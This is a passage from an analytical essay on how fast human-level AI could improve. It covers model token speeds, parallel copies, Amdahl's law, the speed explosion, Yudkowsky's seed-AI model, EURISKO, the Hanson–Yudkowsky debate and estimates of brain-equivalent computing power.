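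Erdil explained why real AI systems come nowhere near those ratios. A tick of the clock is too short for any useful piece of thinking. On the A100, a widely used AI chip with a 1.41 GHz clock, even fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The basic operation of a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers, and the chip needs about 100 microseconds for each multiplication if it is to work efficiently. A typical large model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and every layer needs the result of the one before. That makes 200 multiplications in a row, or 20 milliseconds, for a single token:

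200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second

The clock ticks about 28 million times while the model produces one token, and a neuron firing 200 times a second would fire four times in that period. If each multiplication counts as a step, the chip takes about 50 steps per firing, so most of the ten-millionfold advantage disappears. A multiplication is not really equivalent to a neuron's firing, but it is a much better unit than a clock tick because each multiplication does some of the model's work.

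The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, so its total output is far higher than 50 tokens a second, but this doesn't speed up any single train of thought. Erdil concluded that in early 2024 there was "no meaningful sense" in which AI models thought faster than people, though they were much better at doing many things at once.

Speeds had risen only a little by autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis measured 94 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 89 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 67 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each at its highest-scoring setting. The fastest model on the list, Celeris-1, reached 1,581 but had no intelligence score.

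| Model | Tokens a second | Approximate words a second |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's typical large model, early 2024 | 50 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 38 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 630 |

The last column converts tokens to words at Erdil's rough rate of 50 tokens to 20 words. A fast typist writes about one word a second, so the three leading models wrote roughly thirty to forty times as fast.

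Even that overstates how fast they think, because they write out long chains of reasoning that a person would go through silently or skip. Time per finished task is a better measure. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, took an average of 41.5 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's combined test of knowledge work, coding and science. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, down from about 75 for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person might take much longer on some of these tasks and less time on others, but the models don't finish any of them as instantly as the clock-speed argument suggests.

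Better hardware can speed up a model without changing its parameters. The chip company Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second. It answered a 10,000-token request in 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on the Kimi developer's own service. Some of this 29-fold difference came from software. VentureBeat reported that Cerebras also used custom low-level code and speculative decoding, in which a quick method predicts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them.

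Most companies run their models slower than they could, because they earn more from each chip when many users share it. But some customers will pay extra for speed. For example, Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

Models could probably run much faster than they do now. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern Branwen guesses that a programming task that took a model 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware could take about 10 milliseconds. Chips with a model's parameters permanently wired in and more aggressive cooling would help, as would two software changes, shorter reasoning and smaller models. The estimate is speculative, but it shows how far present speeds are from any known limit. The physical argument of Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore be right about machines that someone could eventually build, even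 though it is little help in predicting the speed of the first human-level AI.

Extra speed would also improve the answers, because the mind could reason more in the same time. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 began to answer after about 11 seconds and scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. At its highest setting, it reasoned for more than ten minutes and scored 59. A machine 57 times as fast could give the better answer in the time the worse one takes now.

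### What a large team of copies could do

If today's chips offer modest speed and a great deal of parallel work, most of the early advantage would come from copies. A thousand researchers do not usually produce a thousand times as much as one. They duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, and some problems have to wait until someone solves an earlier one. A simple way to allow for this is to raise the number of researchers to a power:

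effective output = speed × (number of researchers)^λ

Here λ is the parallelisation exponent. If λ is 1, every extra researcher adds as much as the first, and if λ is below 1, each adds less than the one before.

If λ is 0.6, for example, a team of 100,000 copies working at human speed does the work of 100,000^0.6, or 1,000, researchers whose contributions simply add up. If every copy runs ten times as fast, the team does ten times as much in a year, equal to the work of 10,000 such researchers. If the number of copies increases tenfold instead, the resulting million copies do the work of only about 4,000.

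| λ | 100,000 copies at human speed | 100,000 copies at ten times human speed | 1,000,000 copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| 1.0 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The table shows how much depends on λ. Nobody knows its value for a team of AI copies. Sharing results instantly might raise it by reducing duplicated work, but the copies' tendency to think alike might lower it.

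More argued that a research community could match a fast AI by dividing the work. That is reasonable for one AI, but human teams have diminishing returns too. With λ = 0.6, matching the 100,000 fast copies would take about 4.6 million people working on the same problem. More's other point, that the AI would still have to wait for experimental results, is much harder to answer.

Suppose that a project takes people ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast needs 0.9 years for the thinking and still waits for one, so it finishes in 1.9 years. That is a gain of about 5.3 times. At a hundred times human speed it finishes in 1.09 years. Even an infinitely fast AI needs the full year of waiting, so it can be at most ten times as quick as the people were. In general, if w is the fraction of the project spent waiting and s is the increase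 in thinking speed:

overall gain = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Even a small amount of waiting matters. Waiting took up a tenth of the original project, but it takes up more than half once the thinking is ten times as fast.

Extra copies do not remove this limit either, though they could work on other projects in the meantime. Some waiting can be avoided, since a laboratory with more equipment can run experiments side by side, and a researcher with more time to think may choose better experiments or replace some with simulations. But a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Mathematics requires almost no waiting, so a fast human-level AI should outpace human researchers there long before it does in medicine. One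 commenter on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips, thought millionfold speed-ups were physically possible but expected the physical world to hold back research and development at much lower speeds.

### The speed explosion

If AIs design the chips they run on, faster chips would make the designers faster, and the next chips would arrive sooner. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the "speed explosion" and credits the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Chalmers also quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. It assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience them. Once human-level AIs take over, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months:

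2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Each doubling takes half the time that remains, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. Chalmers pointed out that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but thought the process might still bring machines to the physical limit. The process doesn't require the designers to become more intelligent. Chalmers treated the speed explosion and Good's intelligence explosion as logically independent, though each would strengthen the other.

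The argument fails well before the speed-up reaches the limits of physics, because it wrongly assumes that the whole two years consists of thinking. On this schedule, the twentieth doubling would complete a millionfold speed-up and take two minutes. In that time the AIs would have to design a chip, manufacture it, install it and move themselves onto it. Minds that fast might be able to design the chip, but manufacturing it takes months, and building a new factory takes years.

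Suppose that only a tenth of the first two years, about ten weeks, is spent on manufacturing and other waiting that faster thought cannot shorten. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on, but never less than 0.2 years. Their total time is no longer limited to four years, and by that point the AIs would have completed three doublings, an eightfold speed-up. Progress would still be extremely fast, with 32 doublings in ten years if physics allowed them, but it would settle into exponential growth with a doubling time of about ten weeks. If waiting took up half of the original two years, every doubling would take at least a year.

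The argument also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each one needs twice as much as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed and every doubling takes two years.

Chips have also stopped gaining the kind of speed the argument needs. Clock speeds stalled at nearly 4 GHz around 2005 because chips were getting too hot, although press articles had predicted 10 or 20 GHz. Most later improvements have let chips do more at once, which lets an AI's owners run more copies but does little to speed up each one. By itself, this would only delay the explosion. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of copies multiplies the team's output by about 1.5, and the doubling times add up to just under six years. Manufacturing is the more serious obstacle, because any fixed delay per doubling makes that sum infinite.

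Yudkowsky's 1996 article predicted a singularity by 2021. By the time Chalmers wrote, Yudkowsky had marked the article obsolete and no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

### Better equipped or more intelligent

Some critics say an AI with all these advantages would be better equipped than a person but no more intelligent. It would think in the same ways, with more time, memory and help. A calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any mathematician, but nobody considers it a greater mind. On this view, calling the system a superintelligence wrongly suggests that it has thoughts people could never understand.

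The objection is reasonable as a claim about the word "intelligence". Chalmers himself assumed that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. Stross's test leads to the same conclusion, since a person with the same information and enough time could do whatever the AI did. The objection is less convincing against the AI Advantage. A mind that perceives code directly, or whose view of a chess position is already informed by a million others, may notice things that a person would not think to look for even with unlimited time.

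For forecasting, a system's results matter more than whether it counts as superintelligent. If its outputs appear superintelligent, it will transform the world either way. Chalmers made this reply to philosophers who doubted that a machine could really understand anything, and it applies equally here. Branwen gives the example of a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors without any insight into its opponent, because a high-speed camera lets it see the opponent's move in time to beat it.

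Hardware that provides more speed, copies and memory could make a human-level AI a de facto superintelligence, but only at tasks where these advantages can produce the results. Examples are checking proofs and finding faults in software, where more work reliably brings more results.

Even if Hall was right that people could follow any single piece of the AI's work, they could not keep up with all of it. In one year, the 100,000 fast copies in the example above would produce as much as a single human researcher could in 10,000 years.

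## How intelligence, efficiency and computing power feed each other

More speed, copies or memory do not change an AI's design. But an AI that could rewrite its own program might use those advantages to write a better one, which would get more out of the same hardware. An AI built to do this is usually called a seed AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described it as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to do so again, until it passed human level.

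More had doubted that a human-level AI would be good at making itself smarter. Yudkowsky's reply in *Singularity Analysis* includes a small model of how a seed AI would improve and what could stop it. He posted the main parts to the Extropians list on 7 September 1998 as *Human AI to superhuman*.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

In this model, power and efficiency together determine an AI's intelligence. Power is the raw computing available to the AI. Efficiency is the intelligence it gets from each unit of power, so it depends on how good the software is. A more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence again.

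Computing power changes slowly. Even an AI that had spread across the whole Internet would have to wait months for more, at the pace of Moore's law, unless it was intelligent enough to improve the technology, for example by designing better circuits. But efficiency can rise as soon as the AI finishes rewriting part of its code, so nearly all the improvement has to come from software at first.

If better code brings almost no further gain in intelligence, the process stops. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. An AI might get past a bottleneck by searching ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed, which is much like having ten times the computing power. But this might not be enough if the problem is the AI's architecture, the way its parts are organised.

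At what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. At the Singularity Point, the AI's gains also increase its computing power, because it improves hardware as well as software. He noted that people disagreed about whether intelligence would then grow forever, become infinite in a finite time or level off unimaginably far above human level. If it levelled off any lower, he thought "Inflexion Point" would be the right name.

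### The model in numbers

Yudkowsky described all this in words, apart from a remark about the slope of efficiency plotted against intelligence. The equations here are a reconstruction and are not his. The simplest version treats intelligence as a product:

intelligence = efficiency × power

Suppose that each unit of added intelligence lets the AI improve its code enough to gain k further units. A first gain of g leads to a second gain of kg, a third of k²g and so on. If k is below 1, these add up to a fixed total:

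total gain = g + kg + k²g + ... = g / (1 − k)

Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent of the AI's original intelligence, and each later gain is k times the one before. If k is 0.5, the next gains are 5 per cent and 2.5 per cent, and the total approaches 20 per cent. If k is 0.9, the total approaches 100 per cent, so the AI approaches twice its original intelligence. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

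| k | Gain after 10 rounds (%) | Gain after 50 rounds (%) | Final gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 500 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 159 | about 11,600 | no limit |

The AI is in a bottleneck when k is close to zero and at the Transcend Point when k reaches 1. Just below 1, small differences in k greatly change the final gain, which would be 1,000 per cent at k = 0.99.

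However, k does not determine how long this growth takes. With k at exactly 1, intelligence grows without limit, and after 50 rounds of improvement the AI is six times as intelligent as it was at the start. Those 50 rounds take about seven weeks if each one takes a day, and fifty years if each one takes a year.

In this version k also depends on the hardware, because the same improvement in efficiency yields more intelligence on a larger machine:

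k = power × (rise in efficiency per unit of added intelligence)

If k is 0.6 and grows in proportion to hardware, doubling the AI's hardware raises k to 1.2. An AI that had stalled would then start to take off without any new ideas about intelligence. The real effect would probably be smaller, because ability usually grows more slowly than computing power.

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion without the equation. He thought the Transcend Point almost certainly required a minimum amount of computing power. A vast superintelligence might be able to write a self-improving program for a Mac Plus, a 1980s desktop computer, but he doubted that any human or seed AI could. He also thought that, with the right amount of power, a bottleneck could occur at almost any level of intelligence, including above human level, and last at least until the hardware improved.

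### A wasteful AI and an efficient one

Sceptics usually granted that Moore's law would supply plenty of hardware and asked whether anyone would know what to do with it. Yudkowsky asked instead how much hardware the first seed AI would need. He did not know, so he considered two cases.

In the first scenario, programmers imitate the brain badly, and even a crude, almost unconscious AI needs a hundred times the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky imagined it taking up a tenth of the Internet in twenty years' time and still running at "glacial speeds". But if it reached the Transcend Point, its inefficiency would become an advantage, because once its code was as efficient as the brain's, its old mind would need only 1 per cent of its hardware. He expected that by the time it had used up the other 99 per cent, it would have found further efficiencies and be able to build advanced technology of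 its own.

In the second case, a human-equivalent AI needs only a tenth of the brain's computing power because its programmers did better than the process that wires the brain. It has no spare hardware, and it may not be able to improve on code that is already so efficient, so it could stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power. Yudkowsky was sure that it would eventually get past human level and guessed that this would take ten years at most, though he gave no calculation.

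The product formula shows how differently the two would develop. In the table, the brain has a value of 1 in every column, and the efficient AI's power doubles every eighteen months while its software stays the same.

| AI | Power | Efficiency | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful, at first | 100 | below 0.01 | below 1 |
| Wasteful, after matching the brain's efficiency | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Efficient, at first | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
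| Efficient, after three doublings of power | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Efficient, after ten years | about 10 | 10 | about 100 |

An inefficient AI rises in intelligence more suddenly than an efficient one, because the hardware it needs for the rise is already running, while the efficient AI has to wait for someone to make more chips.

An intelligence of 100 in the last column means something like a hundred human-level copies, or one mind running a hundred times as fast, not a mind a hundred times as deep. So the efficient AI's stall is less complete than Yudkowsky suggested. After three doublings, it could think eight times as fast as at first, even if it had found no improvements to its own design.

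### The bottleneck at architecture

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck on understanding its own architecture. Until it did, it could make its existing parts run better, including the parts that do the optimising, but it could not invent new ones. Once it understood its architecture, it could give itself new abilities or write a better AI from scratch.

Yudkowsky therefore forecast a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards". The rise would begin below human level, pass it quickly and stop only when the AI was intelligent enough to build up its own technology rapidly, probably through nanotechnology. He thought other bottlenecks were more likely to come before this one than after it, but he called the claim that it was the last "just a guess".

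Yudkowsky's precedent was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976. In 1999 Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI. Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, but it stopped making progress because it could not find new heuristics for the areas it reached. EURISKO stored its heuristics as concepts that it could examine and change, so it could apply them to one another.

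Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), reported that about 500 hours of work on mathematics produced 200 interesting new concepts, of which 11 were valuable heuristics. One heuristic was that if a program needs a function's inverse even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute that inverse. EURISKO learned this from cases such as multiplication, which is quick, and factorisation, which is slow. Lenat thought the program would have run better if it had known the rule from the start. A program finding a rule that could improve its own performance is a very small example of the feedback in Yudkowsky's model. Lenat was disappointed that EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to the mathematics it was studying.

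EURISKO did much better at a war game in which players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

EURISKO had a lot of human help. Before it could start on the game, 146 concepts had to be entered by hand. Lenat then reviewed its work every morning, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%, though he thought neither could have won alone.

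Lenat had stored the program's control code in a form that it could modify, but its attempts to do so "always resulted in bugs". This is the most relevant result for Yudkowsky's forecast, though it takes up only one sentence of Lenat's paper. Lenat blamed the bugs partly on the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown added that discovering new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had first expected.

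EURISKO is reasonable evidence for a bottleneck at architecture, because it could improve some of its parts but needed a person to bring it into a new field and could not redesign the procedure that ran it. It never got past that bottleneck, so it provides no evidence for the sharp rise.

For forty years, other researchers also had to rely mostly on Lenat's own account because he kept the source code private. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that a thousand programmers would be playing with it if they could get it. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in a public archive of old Stanford files in late 2023, after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since run it with almost no changes.

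### Whether humans are at a universal bottleneck

Yudkowsky raised an evolutionary version of More's objection against his own position. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence or could be the level where any intelligence gets stuck. He wrote that "the same place as all the other sentients" would be a reasonable guess for where AIs would stop improving. His own "Algernon's Law" also supported the objection. It held that evolution would already have made any simple improvement to human intelligence that had no serious drawback.

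He replied that human intelligence does not design human brains. Genes direct how brains are wired, and thinking brilliantly does not improve the wiring. In the model's terms, greater intelligence does not increase efficiency, so humans have no feedback loop that could have stalled. If evolution did hit a bottleneck, it was in the wiring process, which Yudkowsky thought could optimise a design but probably could not invent a new architecture.

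He also had an explanation for why brains stopped growing. They use about a fifth of the body's energy, and beyond some size extra neurons burden an animal more than they help it. An AI's owners face costs too, but they can buy more processors if they expect the benefits to exceed the expense.

This is a good answer to the evolutionary argument because it removes a reason to expect AIs to stop at human level, but it doesn't show that a human-level mind could improve itself. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether he could do so if he suddenly gained the ability to reprogram his own neurons, and he expected to "accidentally cripple" himself before he got very far. EURISKO had similar trouble with its control code. An AI could try each change on a copy first, which would make mistakes less harmful, but it would still have to work out which changes to try.

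### Hanson's demand for evidence

The day after Yudkowsky posted his extracts, Hanson asked what the conclusions were based on, if not other cases in which intelligence had grown. He said that people had been improving themselves for a long time. They were vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago if intelligence is judged as a six-year-old would judge it, by how much someone knows and can do.

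Hanson thought this history was evidence against a sharp rise. Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they have already made the easy ones. Large, easy improvements are very rare, and most growth comes from many small ones spread across an economy. Hanson had also argued that computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design problems had become harder too. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of big, easy improvements when nobody else had.

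Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the system and was explaining how he thought it would work. He said nature had no self-enhancing intelligences to compare it with. When evolution improved humans, "B" was optimising "A", whereas a seed AI would be "C" optimising "C". Even if people took control of their own genetics, there would still be two separate systems improving each other.

He also disputed that progress had usually been steady. Evolution seemed to him to consist of long periods of stability and sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, and AI research had produced a few big successes "in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He allowed for exceptions such as speech recognition, where researchers had the right principles but too little computing power, and progress was slow and steady. If progress was usually uneven without feedback, he thought, feedback could only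 make the leaps sharper.

Yudkowsky's more general argument was that the process is "inherently unbalanced", because each gain either sustains the reaction or fails to. The sum in the reconstruction does either have a limit or not, but growth can still be gradual, since a k very close to 1 gives a long, fairly steady rise. The world economy also feeds its gains back into growth, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. A sudden rise requires k to jump well above 1, and Yudkowsky's only reason for expecting that was his guess about architecture.

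Hanson argues that each improvement leaves harder problems, which is a reason for k to fall over time. But in all his examples, people's tools and knowledge improved while their brains stayed the same. The examples are good evidence about the difficulty of the problems, but they don't show much about what happens when the problem-solver can change too.

### Recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put the same disagreement into a formula that includes time:

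rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or the AI put into making the system more intelligent. Yudkowsky, by contrast, uses "power" to mean computing hardware. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

Suppose that the AI does all the work and that its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate, as in Hanson's example of the engineers. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. Yudkowsky's bottleneck would be very high recalcitrance that falls sharply once the AI understands its architecture.

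The formula also counts the work of everyone else improving the AI, which the 1998 model mostly ignored. If the AI does 2 per cent of the work on its own improvement, making it 10 per cent more productive increases the total effort by only 0.2 per cent. If it does 90 per cent of the work, the same gain adds 9 per cent. Bostrom therefore attached great importance to the point where the AI's own work becomes the main source of its progress.

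He argued that recalcitrance could be low around human level, partly because a new AI could quickly get more hardware and read the Internet. Readers objected that its developers would probably have used both long before then. If more hardware is cheap and useful, a project is unlikely to wait until its AI matches a human before adding it. The objection is weaker if the AI cannot use these resources until its software reaches some threshold.

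### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

A year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky had returned to the problem in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what the returns are on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI gains by using its abilities to make minds larger, faster or better designed. He also stressed the delay before each return arrives, which he illustrated with the first nuclear reactor.

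The physicist Enrico Fermi started that reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, a ratio physicists call k. The reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to control it, because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

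An AI could gain capability faster by rewriting its code or renting more computers than by building a chip factory. Yudkowsky thought an AI could improve greatly through these faster methods alone, so his argument did not depend on Moore's law continuing. This partly answers the objection that manufacturing delays would stop a speed explosion, but only if the software has enough room for improvement.

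Yudkowsky set out three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each gain takes exponentially more work than the last. For example, if the gain equals the base-10 logarithm of the work done, a million units of work bring the AI a gain of 6 units. Adding those 6 to the million raises the gain only to 6.000003, so reinvestment is practically worthless. In an "intelligence combustion", which Yudkowsky associated with Hanson's view, k is slightly above 1, and AIs gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky himself expected an "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly.

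The historical evidence he collected does not clearly favour any of them:

- Exponential increases in computing power bring only linear increases in a chess program's Elo rating.
- Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the performance of its chips grew faster still.
- Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
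- The number of scientific papers kept growing exponentially, while by one estimate a standard measure of American productivity growth fell from 0.75 to 0.25 per cent a year after the 1970s.

Some of the conflict comes from the units. Adding a fixed number of Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all these cases. Each describes a different kind of investment, and a good theory would have to fit them all.

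By then he and Hanson disagreed mainly about method. Hanson favoured the "outside view", which predicts a new case from the record of similar ones. For example, people estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by planning it in detail. Hanson used the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as his similar cases, each of which brought faster growth. From these he estimated that after the next such change the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

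Yudkowsky preferred an argument from the economist Robert Lucas, who had warned that a statistical pattern may break down when the conditions behind it change. Moore's law, for example, depends on human engineers whose brains run at a constant speed, so there is little reason to expect its schedule to hold during a speed explosion. Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who took the outside view chose different cases. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law, while one online commenter used past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true.

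Yudkowsky is right that the conclusion depends mostly on which comparison is chosen, but his alternative has a similar weakness. A model of underlying causes requires quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the difficulty of the next improvement, and he conceded that there was "a great deal of room for things to go wrong".

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where the returns would be largest. Hanson modeled a future economy of copied human minds, which grew by adding hardware and more copies. Yudkowsky, who had compared one person with six chimpanzees, expected larger or faster minds to be worth more than additional ones, and better-designed minds to be worth the most. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a formal model did not mean he thought it negligible. Yudkowsky wanted each side to state its assumed returns precisely enough to be tested against known history.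 Later growth models attempt this for AI software.

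## Estimating when the hardware and the software will be ready

Each of these growth models starts with an AI that can already do useful work on its own design, but none of them specifies when such an AI will exist. Forecasters tried to answer this by estimating a crossover date, when the available hardware or software becomes sufficient for human-level AI. Hardware and software have separate crossover dates, and human-level AI cannot arrive before the later one. Estimating the hardware date requires knowing the computing power of the human brain and how fast computers improve. The software date depends on how large a program the AI needs and how fast people can produce it. Many people calculated the hardware date, but hardly anyone calculated the software date.

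### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects light, but it also processes the image before sending anything further into the brain. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene, and the retina refreshes the whole set about ten times a second. Robot vision programs did the same job with about 100 computer instructions per detection:

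1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

Engineers at the time would have written this as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec estimated that the brain was about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so he multiplied by that ratio and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

This works out at only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed instead that efficient programs would reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, as the vision programs did.

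The step from the retina to the brain is the weakest. By Moravec's figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10¹² for the brain. Volume may be the better guide, since it also reflects the connections between neurons, but the two estimates differ by a factor of 100.

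Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

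The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do the work of one person, so he asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing power. The power available at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months by the late 1990s. He concluded that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s.

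Personal computers in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so they had to become about a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. That would take until 2017 if speeds doubled every year, or until 2027 if they doubled every eighteen months.

### Bostrom's two estimates

Bostrom used Moravec's figure as the lower end of a range and calculated the upper end by counting every signal in the brain:

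10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise. A program that reproduced a group's combined signal would need far fewer operations.

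The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Reaching the lower figure would take about six doublings, and Bostrom estimated that this would happen between 2004 and 2008. For the upper figure, he gave 2015 if computing power doubled every year and 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months. Those dates fit the unrounded upper figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which would take about 17 doublings to reach.

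The highest estimate of the brain's computing power is more than a thousand times the lowest, yet the resulting dates differ by only 11 to 16 years. With exponential growth in computing power, a large error in the estimate causes a fairly small error in the date, which is why forecasters could be so confident with such poor measurements. Bostrom added that AI researchers might get powerful enough hardware up to ten years later than the owners of the best supercomputers.

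He also offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain well enough to make the software possible in about fifteen years, or by 2012. He expected programmers to copy the brain's learning rules, of which there might be only two or three, and let the machine learn as a child does. He inferred from animal experiments that the cortex needs little built-in knowledge. For example, after surgeons redirected visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features.

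Bostrom later added four postscripts. In 2000 he reported that IBM expected to have a machine faster than 10¹⁵ operations a second by about 2005. In October 2005 the fastest machine was IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴, about a quarter of the expected speed but already more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. He mentioned no comparable advance in general AI. In 2008 he explained that he had only been setting out the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he considered less than 50 per cent likely.

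### Kurzweil and the later estimates

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), also estimated the brain's computing power in two ways similar to Moravec's. One started from a program that located sounds about as well as people do, and gave 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain. The other started from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum and gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020 and the software to follow about a decade later. He thought copying a particular person's mind might take 10¹⁹, because the program would have to simulate individual neurons in detail.

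Kurzweil based his software date on the rapid improvement of brain scans and of models built from them. But *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, points out that he neither measured software progress in years nor compared it with hardware progress. Knowing that scans get twice as sharp every year isn't enough to estimate a date without also knowing how sharp they have to be.

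*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) reports that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the published estimates of the brain's computing power in 2020 and settled on 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. His figure is for matching the brain's abilities by brain-like methods, and it lies between Moravec's estimate and Bostrom's upper estimate.

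Other estimates are higher or much less certain. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) models the brain's circuits and mostly gets results between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.7 × 10¹⁸. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom put the requirement for emulating a human brain between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰.

| Source | What the computer has to do | Operations a second |
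|---|---|---|
| Moravec | match the brain's functions | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith | match the brain's abilities by brain-like methods | 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil | match the brain's functions | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, upper estimate | simulate every neuron simply | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, for copying a person | simulate neurons in detail | 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | emulate the brain, at various levels of detail | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ |

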